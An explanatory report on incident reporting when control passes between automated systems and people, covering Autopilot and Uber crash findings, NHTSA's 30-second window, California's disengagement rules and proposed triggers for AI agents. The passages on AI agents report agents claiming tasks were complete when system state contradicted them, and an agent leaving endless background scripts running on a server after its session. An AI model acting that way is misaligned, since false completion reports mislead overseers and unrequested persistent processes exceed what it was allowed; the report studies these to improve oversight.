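# Incident reporting for AI agents: timing and attribution when control changes hands

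## How a change of control can hide the cause of an incident

Incident reporting means telling a regulator or another outside body that a product or operation may have caused harm. Aviation, healthcare and heavy industry have relied on it for decades. It is now starting to cover AI agents, which are software systems that use an AI model and tools to take actions, such as editing files, sending messages or making payments, with limited human direction. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study by the AI company Anthropic of how people use its products, defines an agent in nearly the same way, as an AI system with tools that let it take actions.

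An *incident* is an event in which an automated system's operation caused or contributed to harm, or may have done so. The definition includes uncertain cases because the people who file a report seldom know the cause yet. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) likewise counts events in which the use of an agent "directly or indirectly" causes harm. Its wording comes from the OECD, whose list of harms includes injury, property damage, disrupted infrastructure and violated rights.

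A *handoff* is a transfer of control over a task, in either direction, between an automated system and a person, another system or another organisation. When a person takes control from an automated system, the handoff is called a *takeover*. Most handoffs are routine, but a handoff causes a problem for incident reporting when it happens between a mistake and the resulting harm. Regulators of automated driving have faced this problem since 2014.

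### Two invented cases

A driver-assistance system is steering a car and holding its speed at 65 miles per hour on a motorway while the driver supervises. A lorry has stopped in the lane ahead, and the system does not slow the car. The system sounds a chime and gives up control 0.8 seconds before impact, so the driver has control when the car hits the lorry. The car covers about 76 feet in those 0.8 seconds, and few drivers could register the chime and brake hard in that time.

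An employee asks an AI agent to write a script to remove duplicate customer records from a database. The agent matches records by postal address alone, so its script treats everyone in a household as one person. It tests the script on a small sample, reports that the work is ready and ends its session. An hour later the employee runs the script, which deletes the records of thousands of real customers. The database log shows a command typed by the employee under their own account, with no agent running.

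A *last-controller rule* attributes an incident to whoever had control at the moment of harm. Under this rule, the driver caused the crash, the employee caused the deletion, and neither automated system appears in the findings. The rule is quick to apply, needs only one time-stamp, and gives the right answer when somebody takes over in good time and then makes an unrelated mistake. The driver should have seen the lorry and the employee could have read the script, so it is reasonable to name them, but the findings should also cover the part each automated system played.

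Very similar crashes have happened on real roads. *Autopilot & First Responder Scenes* (2022), from the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), covers sixteen crashes in which Teslas running the Autopilot driver-assistance system struck emergency or road maintenance vehicles. On average, Autopilot gave up control less than one second before the first impact. The drivers had time to act. Where video existed, the scene ahead would have been visible to them for an average of eight seconds, but in the eleven crashes with more detailed data, no driver took evasive action between five and two seconds before impact. Yet most of the drivers seemed to be complying with the car's own checks on their attention, and NHTSA cautioned that driver misuse "does not necessarily preclude a system defect", particularly if the design makes that misuse foreseeable. In a later document from the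 same investigation, NHTSA reported that in 82% of the 135 incidents where it examined drivers' responses, the driver either never braked or braked less than a second before the crash.

The rule can also err in the opposite direction, by attributing an incident to a system that did not create the situation. A driver might switch the automation on two seconds before a collision, or an employee might ask an agent to repair a database that is already half-corrupted.

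### Four questions that reports merge

A form with a single box for "party in control" invites its reader to settle four separate matters at once:

1. *Reportability*: must somebody report this event?
2. *Control*: who or what had control at each moment before and during the harm?
3. *Attribution*: which parties' actions or omissions contributed?
4. *Liability*: who must answer for it in law?

The best-documented crash of an automated test vehicle shows how much the answers can differ. On 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber had fitted with its own experimental driving system struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An Uber employee sat in the driver's seat to supervise. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal body that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the sequence from the vehicle's data. The system detected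 Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact but never classified her as a pedestrian, and it discarded her tracking history each time it changed its classification. At 1.2 seconds before impact, it determined that a collision was imminent. By design, it then delayed braking for one second to verify the hazard or let the operator act, without alerting her to the delay. An alert sounded 0.2 seconds before impact. At 0.02 seconds, the operator took the steering wheel, which disengaged the system.

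According to the record, the software drove for about 19 minutes and the operator for the last fiftieth of a second, during which the car moved a little over a foot. A last-controller rule would attribute the death to her.

The NTSB also attributes the crash first to the operator, but for a different reason. *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* gives the probable cause as her failure to monitor the road and the system because her phone distracted her throughout the trip. That finding rests on some forty minutes of inattention, and her grip on the wheel at the end played no part in it. The NTSB also listed contributing factors, which include most of what anyone could fix before another crash. These were Uber's inadequate risk assessment, ineffective oversight of its operators, and lack of safeguards against their complacency; Herzberg's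 crossing away from a crosswalk while impaired; and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

Liability was handled separately from the investigation. KQED noted at the time that the investigators' preliminary report did not determine fault. Streetsblog (2019) reported that prosecutors filed no criminal charges against Uber and that the company soon settled with the family.

Whether an incident must be reported should be the easiest of the four to settle, because it has to be settled first. NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) is the current version of the order under which named companies report crashes involving automation. It would cover a crash like Tempe because a person died and the automated system was in use shortly beforehand. The company must report even if it has not verified those facts and nobody has decided who was to blame.

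For software agents, the third question needs the most care. Ezell and colleagues treat an incident as the end of a chain of causes. The causes closest to the harm are "cognitive errors", which are observable flaws in how the agent took in information, interpreted it, chose a course of action or carried it out. Further back are contextual factors, such as the agent's instructions and tools, and system factors, such as its training and the code that connects the model to its tools. In the invented database case, the cognitive error is the decision to match on address. The chain also includes the employee's keystroke, and it may include a vague request that prompted the decision and a test routine that missed the error because it never compared record counts before and after.

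### What the driving levels mean for control

Much of the evidence on handoffs comes from driving, where who had control depends on the type of system. The usual scale, set by the engineering society SAE, runs from Level 0 (no automation) to Level 5. A Level 2 system controls both steering and speed, but the human driver must supervise at all times. A Level 3 system does all the driving in some circumstances, but a person must be ready to take over when prompted. A Level 4 system needs no such person but works only within a limited domain, a restriction that Level 5 removes.

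For reporting, the important distinction is between *driver-assistance systems* (Level 2 and below) and *automated driving systems* (Level 3 and above). NHTSA classifies a prototype by the level it is intended to reach, so a test car like Uber's counts as an automated driving system even with a safety operator aboard.

At Level 2, the driver is always responsible for supervising. A manufacturer can therefore truthfully say that the driver was in charge during any Level 2 crash, but this gives almost no information about what went wrong.

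AI agents have no agreed equivalent of the automation levels used for cars. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) uses a six-level scale from the researcher Reuth Mirsky, on which a level-three agent can recognise that a situation exceeds its competence and pass control to a human. The paper places the agents in its two-week trial at level two. Such labels are less stable for software than for cars, because the user of a coding agent can press a key mid-task to change how much it may do unsupervised.

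### The handoffs an AI agent can make

*Asking a person for approval* transfers a single decision, after which the agent carries on. The person has formally authorised the action, but the approval may mean little. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of Claude Code, the company's programming agent, approve 97% of its permission prompts. Most of those prompts are probably harmless, so the company also ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, replacing one prompt in each session with a plainly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. They caught about 17% of such commands early in a session, but about 5% after fifty or more prompts. Anthropic was arguing for an automated check that blocked 89% of the same commands, and the testers had no property of their own at stake, so the figures may overstate the check's advantage over people.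 Users also don't approve everything by reflex, since they reject 39% of the whole plans the agent presents. Still, a log entry reading "approved by user" is weak evidence that a person exercised judgement.

For an agent, *being interrupted* is the closest equivalent to a driver's takeover. Anthropic found that new users of Claude Code interrupt about 5% of its turns and experienced users about 9%. In 7% of interruptions, the person wanted to do the next step themselves, such as testing, committing or deploying the code. The database case has the same pattern, in which the agent does the work and a person takes the final, consequential step.

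*Returning unfinished work* happens when the agent stops on its own. In Claude Code, 35% of these stops happen because the agent needs someone to choose between approaches, and 12% because it lacks credentials. The person who receives the work also receives whatever state the agent has left behind. It is worse when unfinished work is labelled as finished. Shapira and colleagues recorded several cases in which agents reported a task complete when the state of the underlying system contradicted the report. Anyone who acts on such a report takes control with a false understanding of the system's state.

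*Delegating to another agent* adds a handoff that involves no person. Researchers disagree about what that handoff transfers. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) defines delegation as the transfer of authority to execute a task. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) uses a broader definition that also includes a transfer of responsibility and accountability and clear boundaries between roles. Attribution goes wrong when only authority is transferred, which can happen in a single message, and nobody has settled who answers for the result.

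When an agent passes work to another company's system, the evidence of what happened is divided between the two companies. Google's *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification*, an open standard for communication between agents from different vendors, lets agents cooperate without access to one another's internal state. The Agentic AI Foundation explains that the sending side sees a description of the remote agent, a task number and the states the task passes through, but not the remote agent's tools, memory or plan. An outsider who is harmed may see even less. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) points out that the affected service can observe the hostile traffic and the accounts behind it, but can't identify from these the model's vendor or the session that produced the traffic.

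Leaving a scheduled process running may not look like a handoff. In the trial by Shapira and colleagues, a researcher asked an agent named Ash to keep watch on a file. Ash started two background scripts that looped endlessly and announced "Setup Complete!" The researcher was not the agent's owner, but the scripts stayed on the owner's server. If the scripts had filled the server's disk a month later, no agent session would have been open and nobody would have been giving instructions. A rule that attributes an incident to whoever last had control would then identify either nobody or the owner, who had not asked for the scripts.

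### Three sources of misleading attribution

The best-known explanation for a last-moment handoff is deliberate manipulation. A manufacturer could program its automation to disengage just before a crash, then announce that it was off. A software company could similarly require a user's click before every risky command so that it could blame the user. The Autopilot findings added to this suspicion, and Futurism wrote that they cast doubt on crash reports that had seemed to clear the system. The NHTSA document gives the timing of the disengagements but makes no finding about motive.

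Sensible design can produce an identical record. Uber's system disengaged whenever the operator steered or braked, so that she could overrule it, and it could also disengage suddenly when it detected a fault. Control therefore tends to pass to the person just when things are going wrong. Similarly, an automated check in Claude Code normally reviews the agent's actions, but after it blocks three in a row, or twenty in a session, the software asks the user instead, according to Anthropic. For certain actions that the check will never approve, such as sending secrets outside the company, the user must leave the automatic mode or run the command by hand. Both precautions are reasonable, but they also make the riskiest commands the most likely to be recorded under a human's name.

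People can also misclassify an incident by honest mistake. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, the agency's guide to its crash data, records that companies have reported Level 2 systems as automated driving systems and vice versa. An employee filling in a form after the database failure could make a similar mistake by ticking "human error", since a human did run the script.

A disengagement 0.8 seconds before impact leaves the same time-stamp whether an engineer meant to deceive, a safety feature worked as intended or a clerk misread a category. Evidence of motive is in design documents and internal messages, mostly held by the company under suspicion. Obtaining it can take years, but the most serious crash reports under the NHTSA order are due within five days. A workable rule therefore has to work without proof of intent. It can rely on facts that a record can establish,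 such as whether the automated system was active at any time in a set period before the harm. For vehicles in the United States, that period is 30 seconds. A company then gains nothing by switching its system off at the last instant, and a company with an honest safety feature can file without defending its motives. Intent still matters in enforcement, where NHTSA can seek penalties for untruthful reports. The drawback is that some reports will concern events in which the automation did nothing wrong, which is tolerable only if everyone who reads them understands that a report is not a finding of cause.

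## Choosing what triggers a report: lessons from California's disengagement reports

A *trigger* is the event that makes a report compulsory. When the concern is handoffs, the natural trigger is the handoff itself, so a company reports every time a person has to take control from the machine. California applied a version of this trigger to automated test vehicles from 2014 to 2026. Its Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) then abolished it and published the reasons, so the state's experience is a useful test of whether counting takeovers works.

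### The rule from 2014 to 2026

*Disengagement* usually means any deactivation of a vehicle's automated mode, but California's legal definition was narrower. *Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode* (Cal. Code Regs. tit. 13 § 227.50), as it stood in 2024, counted a deactivation if it followed a detected failure in the technology, or if safe operation required the test driver to "take immediate manual control of the vehicle". For cars with no driver aboard, a deactivation counted if the safety of the vehicle, its occupants or the public required it. The section became operative on 16 September 2014, according to its history note.

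Each company filed one report a year, due on 1 January, for the twelve months to 30 November, so a disengagement on 1 December could stay out of the public record for thirteen months. For every disengagement, the report gave the type of road, whether a driver was aboard, a plain-language account of the cause, and whether the technology, the test driver, a remote operator or a passenger had initiated it. The report also gave the miles each vehicle had driven in automated mode each month.

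The word "requires" gave companies much of their discretion. A test driver who grabs the wheel as the car drifts towards a parked van can't know whether the car would have corrected itself. In practice, the company decided afterwards whether safety had required the takeover. Harris (2017), in *The 2,578 Problems With Self-Driving Cars*, reported that Waymo's drivers took over many thousands of times a year. Waymo then simulated what the car would have done if left alone, and reported only the cases in which it would have done something unsafe, which came to 124 for 2016.

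This method has some merit, because many takeovers have nothing to do with safety, and a simulation is probably a better guide to which ones do than a startled driver's opinion. But the same company built the simulator and the car, so both may contain the same mistaken assumption about, say, how pedestrians behave. The annual report also had no place to list the takeovers that the simulation had ruled out, so outsiders could not check them.

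### Why the figures misled

Nine companies reported 2,578 disengagements for 2016. Waymo drove more than 95% of the miles and reported fewer than 5% of the disengagements. Bosch reported more than half of them, from three cars that together drove 983 miles.

| Company, 2016 | Automated miles | Disengagements | Per 1,000 miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 635,868 | 124 | 0.2 |
| Tesla | 550 | 182 | 331 |
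| Bosch | 983 | over 1,400 | 1,467 |

Harris warned against reading the last column as a safety ranking, because companies counted disengagements in their own ways and used their permits for different things. Only Waymo and Cruise, which General Motors had recently bought, had large general-purpose test programmes. Several of the world's biggest carmakers drove less than 1,000 miles each. Bryant Walker Smith, a professor at the University of South Carolina, thought that low mileage with many disengagements suggested engineers had borrowed a local car to gather data for one project. Nearly all of Tesla's 182 disengagements came from four cars over one long weekend in October, possibly during the filming of a promotional video. Tesla had reported none the year before.

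Following one company over time removes some of these problems, but not all. Cruise's rate fell from over 500 per 1,000 miles in June 2015 to under 3 in September 2016, but its cars covered less than five miles in the earlier month, so the starting rate represents only two or three events. Waymo's rate fell from 0.8 to 0.2 in a year. Its simulations give firmer support for an improvement, since they predicted 13 collisions in 2015 and 9 in 2016, when the cars drove 50% further. Walker Smith agreed that the report seemed to show substantial progress. He still wanted to know whether the car could have pulled over by itself when the system disengaged, instead of handing control straight to the driver, which the disengagement count could not show.

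The count also rewarded companies for intervening less. A company could improve its rate by building a better car, but also by choosing easier roads or employing drivers who waited longer before taking the wheel. The rate could improve even without an improper instruction from the company, since an inattentive driver also intervenes less. Uber's fatal trip in Tempe would have scored well on disengagements per mile until the crash.

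Companies could avoid California's reporting trigger by testing in other states. Uber, for example, was not reporting disengagement figures in early 2017. It had abandoned a San Francisco pilot in 2016 rather than apply for a California testing permit, and was now testing in Arizona and Pennsylvania, which did not require disengagement reports.

### What the reports were good for

None of the 2,578 disengagements in 2016 resulted in an accident, so a rule triggered only by crashes would have produced no information about them. The disengagement reports showed who was testing, how far they drove, on what kinds of road and what was going wrong, a view Harris called unique. For example, they showed that software problems accounted for 51 of Waymo's 124 disengagements, and that Honda and Volkswagen held permits but drove no automated miles on the state's public roads.

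The disengagement reports' coverage shrank as the industry grew, because the reporting duty applied only to vehicles on testing permits. The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), a background paper for legislators, puts all companies' test driving at just over 9 million miles in the year to November 2025. Waymo, which also holds a permit for commercial deployment, drove 61.5 million miles between 2023 and the third quarter of 2025, over half of them with passengers. Companies did not have to report disengagements under a deployment permit, so the public had less information about the cars that carried the most people. Rules for AI agents could repeat this mistake by requiring reports during trials and pilot schemes but not after launch.

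### What California adopted in 2026

The DMV first planned to extend the old rule. Its 2025 proposal, which appears as struck-out text in the California DMV's *Express Terms*, would have made companies report monthly and count any deactivation that a test driver determined to be "appropriate". It would also have counted the car's own emergency stops and, for driverless cars, interventions by remote staff that the car had not requested. The only exemptions were for planned tests and for reaching the edge of the car's permitted area. Companies could not have used simulation to exclude events from their reports.

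In its *Final Statement of Reasons*, the California DMV accepted the companies' objection that disengagements often happen for discretionary or routine reasons and so have the least direct connection with safety of the measures under discussion. It wanted data on failures, not on "operational decisions or conservative safety practices". That is a fair criticism of a count that mixes emergencies with shift changes. But the department also wrote that the old rule had covered any deactivation, including precautionary and routine ones. The text in force in 2024 was narrower, and the description fits the abandoned proposal much better. Part of the case against the old trigger was therefore aimed at something California had never required, although some companies may have reported as if it had.

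The adopted text, the California DMV's *Order to Adopt*, replaces disengagement reports with four monthly returns:

- **System failures.** A company reports each takeover that a test driver makes in response to a malfunction that prevents the automated driving system from reliably doing its part of the driving.
- **Immobilisations.** A driverless car stops in an active traffic lane and cannot continue, so that someone has to retrieve it or drive it away, at the scene or remotely.
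- **Hard braking.** The automated system cuts the car's speed by at least 3 metres per second (about 7 miles per hour), braking at more than 5 metres per second squared for at least half a second, on a road with a posted limit of 35 miles per hour or more.
- **Miles travelled.** The company gives its automated test miles, with separate totals for testing with and without a driver.

A company with nothing to report must say so in a return. Companies send the state the same crash reports they file under the federal order. According to the California State Assembly, all of these duties except the duty to report hard braking also apply to deployed vehicles, which closes the largest gap in the old system.

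The regulations became law on 28 April 2026. The California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) announced that some provisions took effect immediately and others would take effect later. The four monthly duties start 120 days after the regulations' effective date, which would be 26 August 2026 if the effective date was 28 April. The crash-reporting section does not have this delay. The rules may not last in this form. Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, reports that the California Teamsters union had vowed legal action and that leading state and federal policymakers had promised to overturn or negate the regulations.

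The clearest gain is in the reporting of immobilisations. San Francisco's transport authority complained in 2023 that driverless cars were blocking traffic for minutes to hours. It thought the reported cases were a fraction of the total, because most happened late at night, when few people were around to notice. The department had learned of such events only from social media and the news, according to the Assembly's paper. These events are in effect failed handoffs, because the car cannot continue and nobody is there to take over. A company must now state how long the car was stopped, what its staff tried, who finally moved it, and whether it was blocking emergency vehicles or standing on rail tracks.

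The definition also doesn't require anyone to be at fault. In 2023, activists disabled driverless cars by placing traffic cones on their bonnets. Under the new rule, such a stop is reportable if someone then has to drive the car away, even though the company did nothing wrong. A car that starts moving again by itself, or after advice from a remote assistant, appears to be exempt. This exemption could cover many of the Waymo cars that stopped during San Francisco's power cut in December 2025, since they eventually completed their trips.

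Hard braking matters because other drivers run into cars that stop without warning. The Assembly's paper cites an analysis in *Accident Analysis & Prevention* in which rear-end collisions made up 58% of the automated-vehicle crashes reported to the DMV from 2018 to 2022. The DMV limited the trigger to faster roads, where unexpected braking is more likely to cause a collision, and worried that counting harmless manoeuvres would mislead the public. It also dropped a plan to make companies describe the causes of each event, because that would have required manual review. Software can extract most of the remaining required data from the car's own records. One field records the type of object the system perceived, and its options include "no recognized object", so an analyst can distinguish a sensible stop for a pedestrian from one with no apparent cause.

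### Whether "in response to a system failure" returns the discretion

A company applying the new takeover rule has to judge whether the system malfunctioned and whether the driver took over because of it. Some malfunctions are indisputable. In October 2021, a Pony.ai test car hit a road divider and a traffic sign within 2.5 seconds of its driving system shutting down. Federal investigators traced the shutdown to tiny rounding discrepancies that a diagnostic check could misread as an error in the car's location.

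Bad decisions by working software are harder to classify. Suppose the Tempe crash had happened under California's rules, and the operator had looked up and braked three seconds before impact. Uber's software was failing to recognise a pedestrian, but no component had broken and the program was running as written. The old definition covered that takeover because safe operation required it. Under the new definition, someone at the company must first classify the software's behaviour as a malfunction. On a fair reading it should qualify, because the definition includes "degraded or inhibited" performance. A company could reply that the system was poorly designed but its performance was not degraded, because it did what it was designed to do.

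The hard-braking rule would not reliably cover this rescue either, because it applies to braking by the automated driving system, and here a human pressed the pedal. A takeover that prevents a death could therefore go unreported under both headings, even though engineers would learn the most from it.

The ban on simulation only partly helps. The adopted text requires companies to report all system failures "irrespective of the results of simulations", so a company can no longer omit a failure because a simulation suggests the car would probably have missed the cyclist. But the ban does not prevent a company from using a simulation earlier, to conclude that the car was coping and that there was no failure to report.

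The department has some defences. It can demand sensor data from the 30 seconds before an event, and it can suspend the permit of a company that breaks the rules. Companies must file even when they have nothing to report, so leaving out an event makes the filing false. The California DMV's *Dynamic Driving Task Performance Relevant System Failure Reporting Template* also supports a broad reading of "system failure". Its nine cause codes include weather, construction and the actions of other road users, none of which is a malfunction in the ordinary sense. But the department can only ask about events it has heard of, and the form has no field for who initiated the takeover, which the old annual report included, or for the software version, which the abandoned proposal would have added.

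So the new wording returns discretion to the company, but at a different point. Its underlying fault is that reporting depends on a finding about cause. The company, which has an interest in the answer, decides privately what caused an event before anyone outside learns that it happened. A safer design would use a measurable trigger, such as any takeover in which the driver brakes or steers harder than a set threshold. The company would then give its view of the cause in the report.

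### Four possible triggers for AI agents

A rule for software agents could use a human interruption, a system failure, a harm or a near miss as its trigger. The database case from the previous section, in which an employee runs an agent's faulty script and deletes real customers' records, helps show how these triggers differ. The table adds a version in which the employee notices at once and restores everything from a backup.

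| Trigger | Records lost | Records restored in minutes | Who decides whether it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every human interruption | No report | No report | Nobody; software can count it |
| Every system failure | Report only if the company calls the script a failure | The same | The company |
| Harm | Report | Probably no report | Whoever assesses the damage |
| Near miss, defined by measurable events | Covered as harm | Report, if restoring a backup is on the list | Nobody, once the list is fixed |

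**Interruptions** are hard to interpret, though they are easy to count. Anthropic found that new Claude Code users interrupt 5% of turns and experienced users 9%. At those rates, a firm with 1,000 programmers who each take 100 turns a day would generate between 5,000 and 9,000 reports daily. Most would involve something like a programmer changing their mind. The database case would produce no report, because the employee never interrupted anything.

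A fall in the published interruption rate is just as hard to interpret, because it can mean either that the agent makes fewer errors or that users catch a smaller share of them. As a simplification, the interruption rate is the agent's error rate multiplied by the share of errors that users catch, plus the rate of routine interruptions. Suppose an agent errs in 10% of its turns, users catch half of the errors, and they interrupt another 1% of turns for routine reasons. The interruption rate is 6%, and 5% of turns contain an uncaught error. The interruption rate could fall to 3.5% because the agent makes half as many errors, which lowers uncaught errors to 2.5% of turns, or because users catch only a quarter of the errors, which raises uncaught errors to 7.5%, three times as many.

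Interruptions could realistically fall because users have become less vigilant. In Anthropic's experiment with planted dangerous commands, the share that testers caught fell by more than two thirds over a long session, though the commands remained just as dangerous. Experienced users interrupt more often than new ones, but they may be letting the agent run further and stepping in when something looks off, so their higher rate doesn't show that it serves them worse. To interpret an interruption rate, a regulator would need a separate measure of vigilance, such as the share of planted errors that users catch. If that share holds steady while interruptions fall, the agent has probably improved, provided that its tasks have not become easier. Interruption counts are worth collecting alongside such a measure as background to other reports, but they make a poor trigger for reporting.

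**System failures** would be a more troublesome trigger for agents than for cars. A lost connection, a crashed tool or an expired password is plainly a failure, and a log will show it. The decision to treat everyone at one address as the same customer is not a failure in that sense. The model ran normally, the script had no syntax errors, and its test on a small sample succeeded. A vendor could sincerely report that its product had no failures that month. Ezell and colleagues call this kind of mistake a cognitive error, and identifying one usually takes an investigation. A rule that requires a diagnosis before an incident is reportable will produce thousands of reports of time-outs and miss the errors of judgement that make agents dangerous.

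**Harm** is harder for the vendor to dispute, and every reporting system needs it as a trigger, but it comes late. California's 2016 figures show how much can go wrong in testing before a collision. Harm from software can also be slow to surface, as when a customer whose record was wrongly deleted discovers months later that a policy has lapsed. A trigger limited to harm also makes reporting depend partly on luck, because a bad script may do no harm if the company happens to have a recent backup.

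**Near misses** fill that gap only if the rule avoids the phrase "could have caused harm", which would bring back Waymo's simulations in another form. California's braking and immobilisation rules suggest a better approach, which is to list events that a machine can detect and that tend to accompany trouble. For agents, such a list might include:

- restoring data from a backup after an agent, or code that an agent wrote, has changed it;
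- a person manually running a command that an automated safety check had blocked;
- an agent reporting a task complete when the state of the system contradicts the report;
- a process that an agent started and that is still running after a set period with no session open;
- an agent stopping partway through a change to a live system, so that a person has to repair it.

The last item follows California's rule that a car counts as immobilised only if it stops in an active traffic lane, which excludes a car that stops in a parking bay. Similarly, an agent that pauses to ask which of two designs the user prefers has not caused an incident.

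Measurable triggers can also create bad incentives. A carmaker could tune its brakes to stay just under 5 metres per second squared, even where stopping harder would be safer. A software company might hesitate to restore a backup if every restoration looked like an admission of fault. These are milder forms of the old incentive to intervene less. California's monthly returns weaken it by listing a hard stop as one row in a table, without implying fault. An agent rule could do the same by requiring individual reports for harm and monthly totals for near misses, alongside the number of actions the agents took. The vendor would then have to file a report whether or not it thought the system had failed, and its opinion would be one field in that report.

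Even with a harm trigger, a reporting rule must specify whether it covers agents whose sessions ended before the harm. In the database case, the agent's session ended an hour before the employee ran the script, so a rule that covers only agents active at the moment of harm would require no report.

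## Setting the look-back window: the 30-second rule for vehicle crashes

A *look-back window* is the period before the harm in which an automated system's involvement makes the incident reportable. Without one, a company would report only the crashes that happened while its system was on. The hypothetical lorry crash, in which the system gave up control 0.8 seconds before impact, would go unreported. NHTSA's Standing General Order sets the window at 30 seconds, and the agency has refused at least two requests from companies to cut it to five.

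### The test, clause by clause

Under the current version of the order, which NHTSA issued in April 2025, a company must report a crash promptly if it meets three conditions:

- **Crash.** It happened on a publicly accessible road in the United States and involved a vehicle with the company's automated driving system or Level 2 driver-assistance system.
- **Window.** The system was engaged at any time from 30 seconds before the crash began until the crash ended.
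- **Outcome.** Somebody died or went to hospital for treatment, a vehicle struck a vulnerable road user, or an air bag deployed. For automated driving systems, a tow-away also counts.

A car can be involved in a crash without touching anything. If an automated car brakes for no reason and the two cars behind it collide with each other, the crash counts as involving the automated car once someone alleges that its braking contributed. In *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2021), a notice answering companies' complaints about the order, NHTSA explained that "contribute" has its ordinary meaning of playing a significant part.

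The 30 seconds are counted back from the start of the crash. In a collision with several impacts, a system that switched off 25 seconds before the first impact is therefore within the window, however long the collision lasts. The order does not define when a crash begins, so a company could count from the first impact in a pile-up or from the first one involving its own car.

A crash can be reportable because of its outcome for anyone involved, such as an air bag deploying in the other driver's car or the death of someone who was not in the automated vehicle. "Vulnerable road user" means anyone who is not in a motor vehicle with more than three wheels, including pedestrians, cyclists, motorcyclists and people in wheelchairs.

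For automated driving systems, companies must also report less serious crashes monthly, using the same 30-second window. These are crashes likely to have caused more than $1,000 in property damage, and crashes with less damage in which the automated car was the only vehicle or struck something.

Under the test, the reason the system was off at impact does not affect whether a report is due. The driver may have taken over, the software may have failed, or the car may have reached the edge of the area where it is designed to work.

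### What counts as "engaged"

The original 2021 version of NHTSA's *Standing General Order 2021-01* used the word "engaged" without defining it, which left a gap for failed handoffs. Suppose a driver presses the button to turn on automated steering, but the camera cannot read the road markings, so the system declines and shows a small grey icon. The driver misses the icon, believes the car is steering itself and looks down at a phone, and the car drifts into a barrier. Under the 2021 text, the company could have argued that its system was never engaged.

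NHTSA's *Second Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2023) closed this gap. "Engaged" now includes any attempt to transfer partial or full control to the system within the window, even if the attempt is "rejected, aborted, or underway". The window therefore covers crashes just after a driver tries to hand control to the system, as well as those just after a driver takes control from it.

The definition still depends on an action that the car can record. A driver might switch the system off on a slip road, forget doing so, let go of the wheel two minutes later and crash. That driver is as mistaken about who is steering as the one who missed the icon, but the crash is not reportable because nobody tried to engage the system in the 30 seconds before it. A rule that covered such crashes would have to depend on what the driver believed, which a company cannot read from a log.

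### How the order has changed

NHTSA has amended the order three times. The first amendment, in August 2021, did not substantively change the requirements, according to *NHTSA Amends Standing General Order on Automated Vehicle Crash Reporting* (2021), a post on the legal blog Inside Global Tech. The other versions differ as follows.

| | June 2021 | April 2023 | April 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Window | 30 seconds | 30 seconds | 30 seconds |
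| "Engaged" | Not defined | Includes failed and unfinished attempts | Same as 2023 |
| Vulnerable road users | Any involvement | Any involvement | Only if a vehicle strikes them |
| Level 2 tow-away with no other listed outcome | Reportable | Reportable | Not reportable |
| Minor crashes of automated driving systems | All | All | Only those above a damage threshold, or in which the car was alone or struck something |

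The 30-second window has stayed the same through every revision, but fewer outcomes now make a crash reportable. Before 2025, a crash counted as involving a vulnerable road user if that person had allegedly influenced any part of the driving. If a Level 2 car hit a tree while avoiding a cyclist who had swerved, the crash was reportable even if the cyclist was unhurt. Such a crash is now reportable only if it causes a death, a hospital visit or an air bag deployment.

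The outcome list probably limits the number of reports more than the window does. NHTSA found in *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024), a crash analysis from its Autopilot investigation, that only 18% of crashes reported to US police in 2021 included an air bag deployment. Dropping Level 2 tow-aways from the list matters most for handoffs, because a driver who fails to regain control may leave the road at a modest speed and need a tow truck but no ambulance.

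The 2025 version took effect on 16 June of that year and expires in April 2028, three years after it was issued, unless NHTSA renews or replaces it. To collect the reports, NHTSA also needs approval from the Office of Management and Budget, the White House office that reviews federal paperwork. In *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), a notice from May, NHTSA asked for three more years of approval and kept the order unchanged. It also said it planned to codify the order, which would make it a permanent regulation, but it had not yet published a proposed rule.

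### Why 30 seconds

NHTSA gave no reason for choosing 30 seconds in its original order. It first defended the choice in December 2021, when Aurora, a developer of automated driving systems, asked for five seconds. NHTSA replied that a shorter window could keep it from learning of a potential defect and would not meaningfully reduce companies' work. That explains why NHTSA preferred 30 seconds to five, but the same argument would also support a 60-second window.

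In the 2026 notice, NHTSA said it considers 30 seconds appropriate because control takes time to pass between the driver and the system, and because of "potential mode confusion". *Mode confusion* is a driver's mistaken belief about what the car is doing, such as thinking the car is steering when it is not. NHTSA added that changing the window would make new reports difficult to compare with old ones.

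Both concerns are reasonable, but neither justifies 30 seconds in particular. The agency cited no experiment in which drivers needed that long to recover, and it invited further data and research while it works on the permanent rule. Comparability with earlier reports would justify keeping almost any number that an agency had used for five years. So 30 seconds is best understood as a cautious round figure, and the evidence for it has to come from crashes.

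### What the Autopilot investigation found

The best public evidence on the timing of handoffs comes from EA22-002, NHTSA's investigation of Tesla's Autopilot, which ran from June 2022 to April 2024. The investigation stemmed from sixteen crashes at emergency and road-maintenance scenes in which Autopilot disengaged, on average, less than one second before impact. A reporting rule without a look-back window would probably have missed most of them. Because this is an average, some of the handoffs may have come earlier.

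The timing does not show that Tesla designed Autopilot to switch off so that the company could blame the driver. According to NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2022), the summary that opened the investigation, forward-collision warnings sounded immediately before impact in most of the sixteen crashes, and automatic emergency braking then intervened in about half. A system that detects an obstacle too late and abandons its planned path would leave the same record. Twelve of the sixteen crashes happened before NHTSA's June 2021 order, so the software in those cars cannot have been a response to the order.

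A last-second shutdown would not have improved Tesla's own statistics either, because the company already counted crashes within five seconds of a deactivation. It could still have helped Tesla in court or in the press, and the investigation does not rule out that motive. The timing shows only that drivers usually got control back too late to use it.

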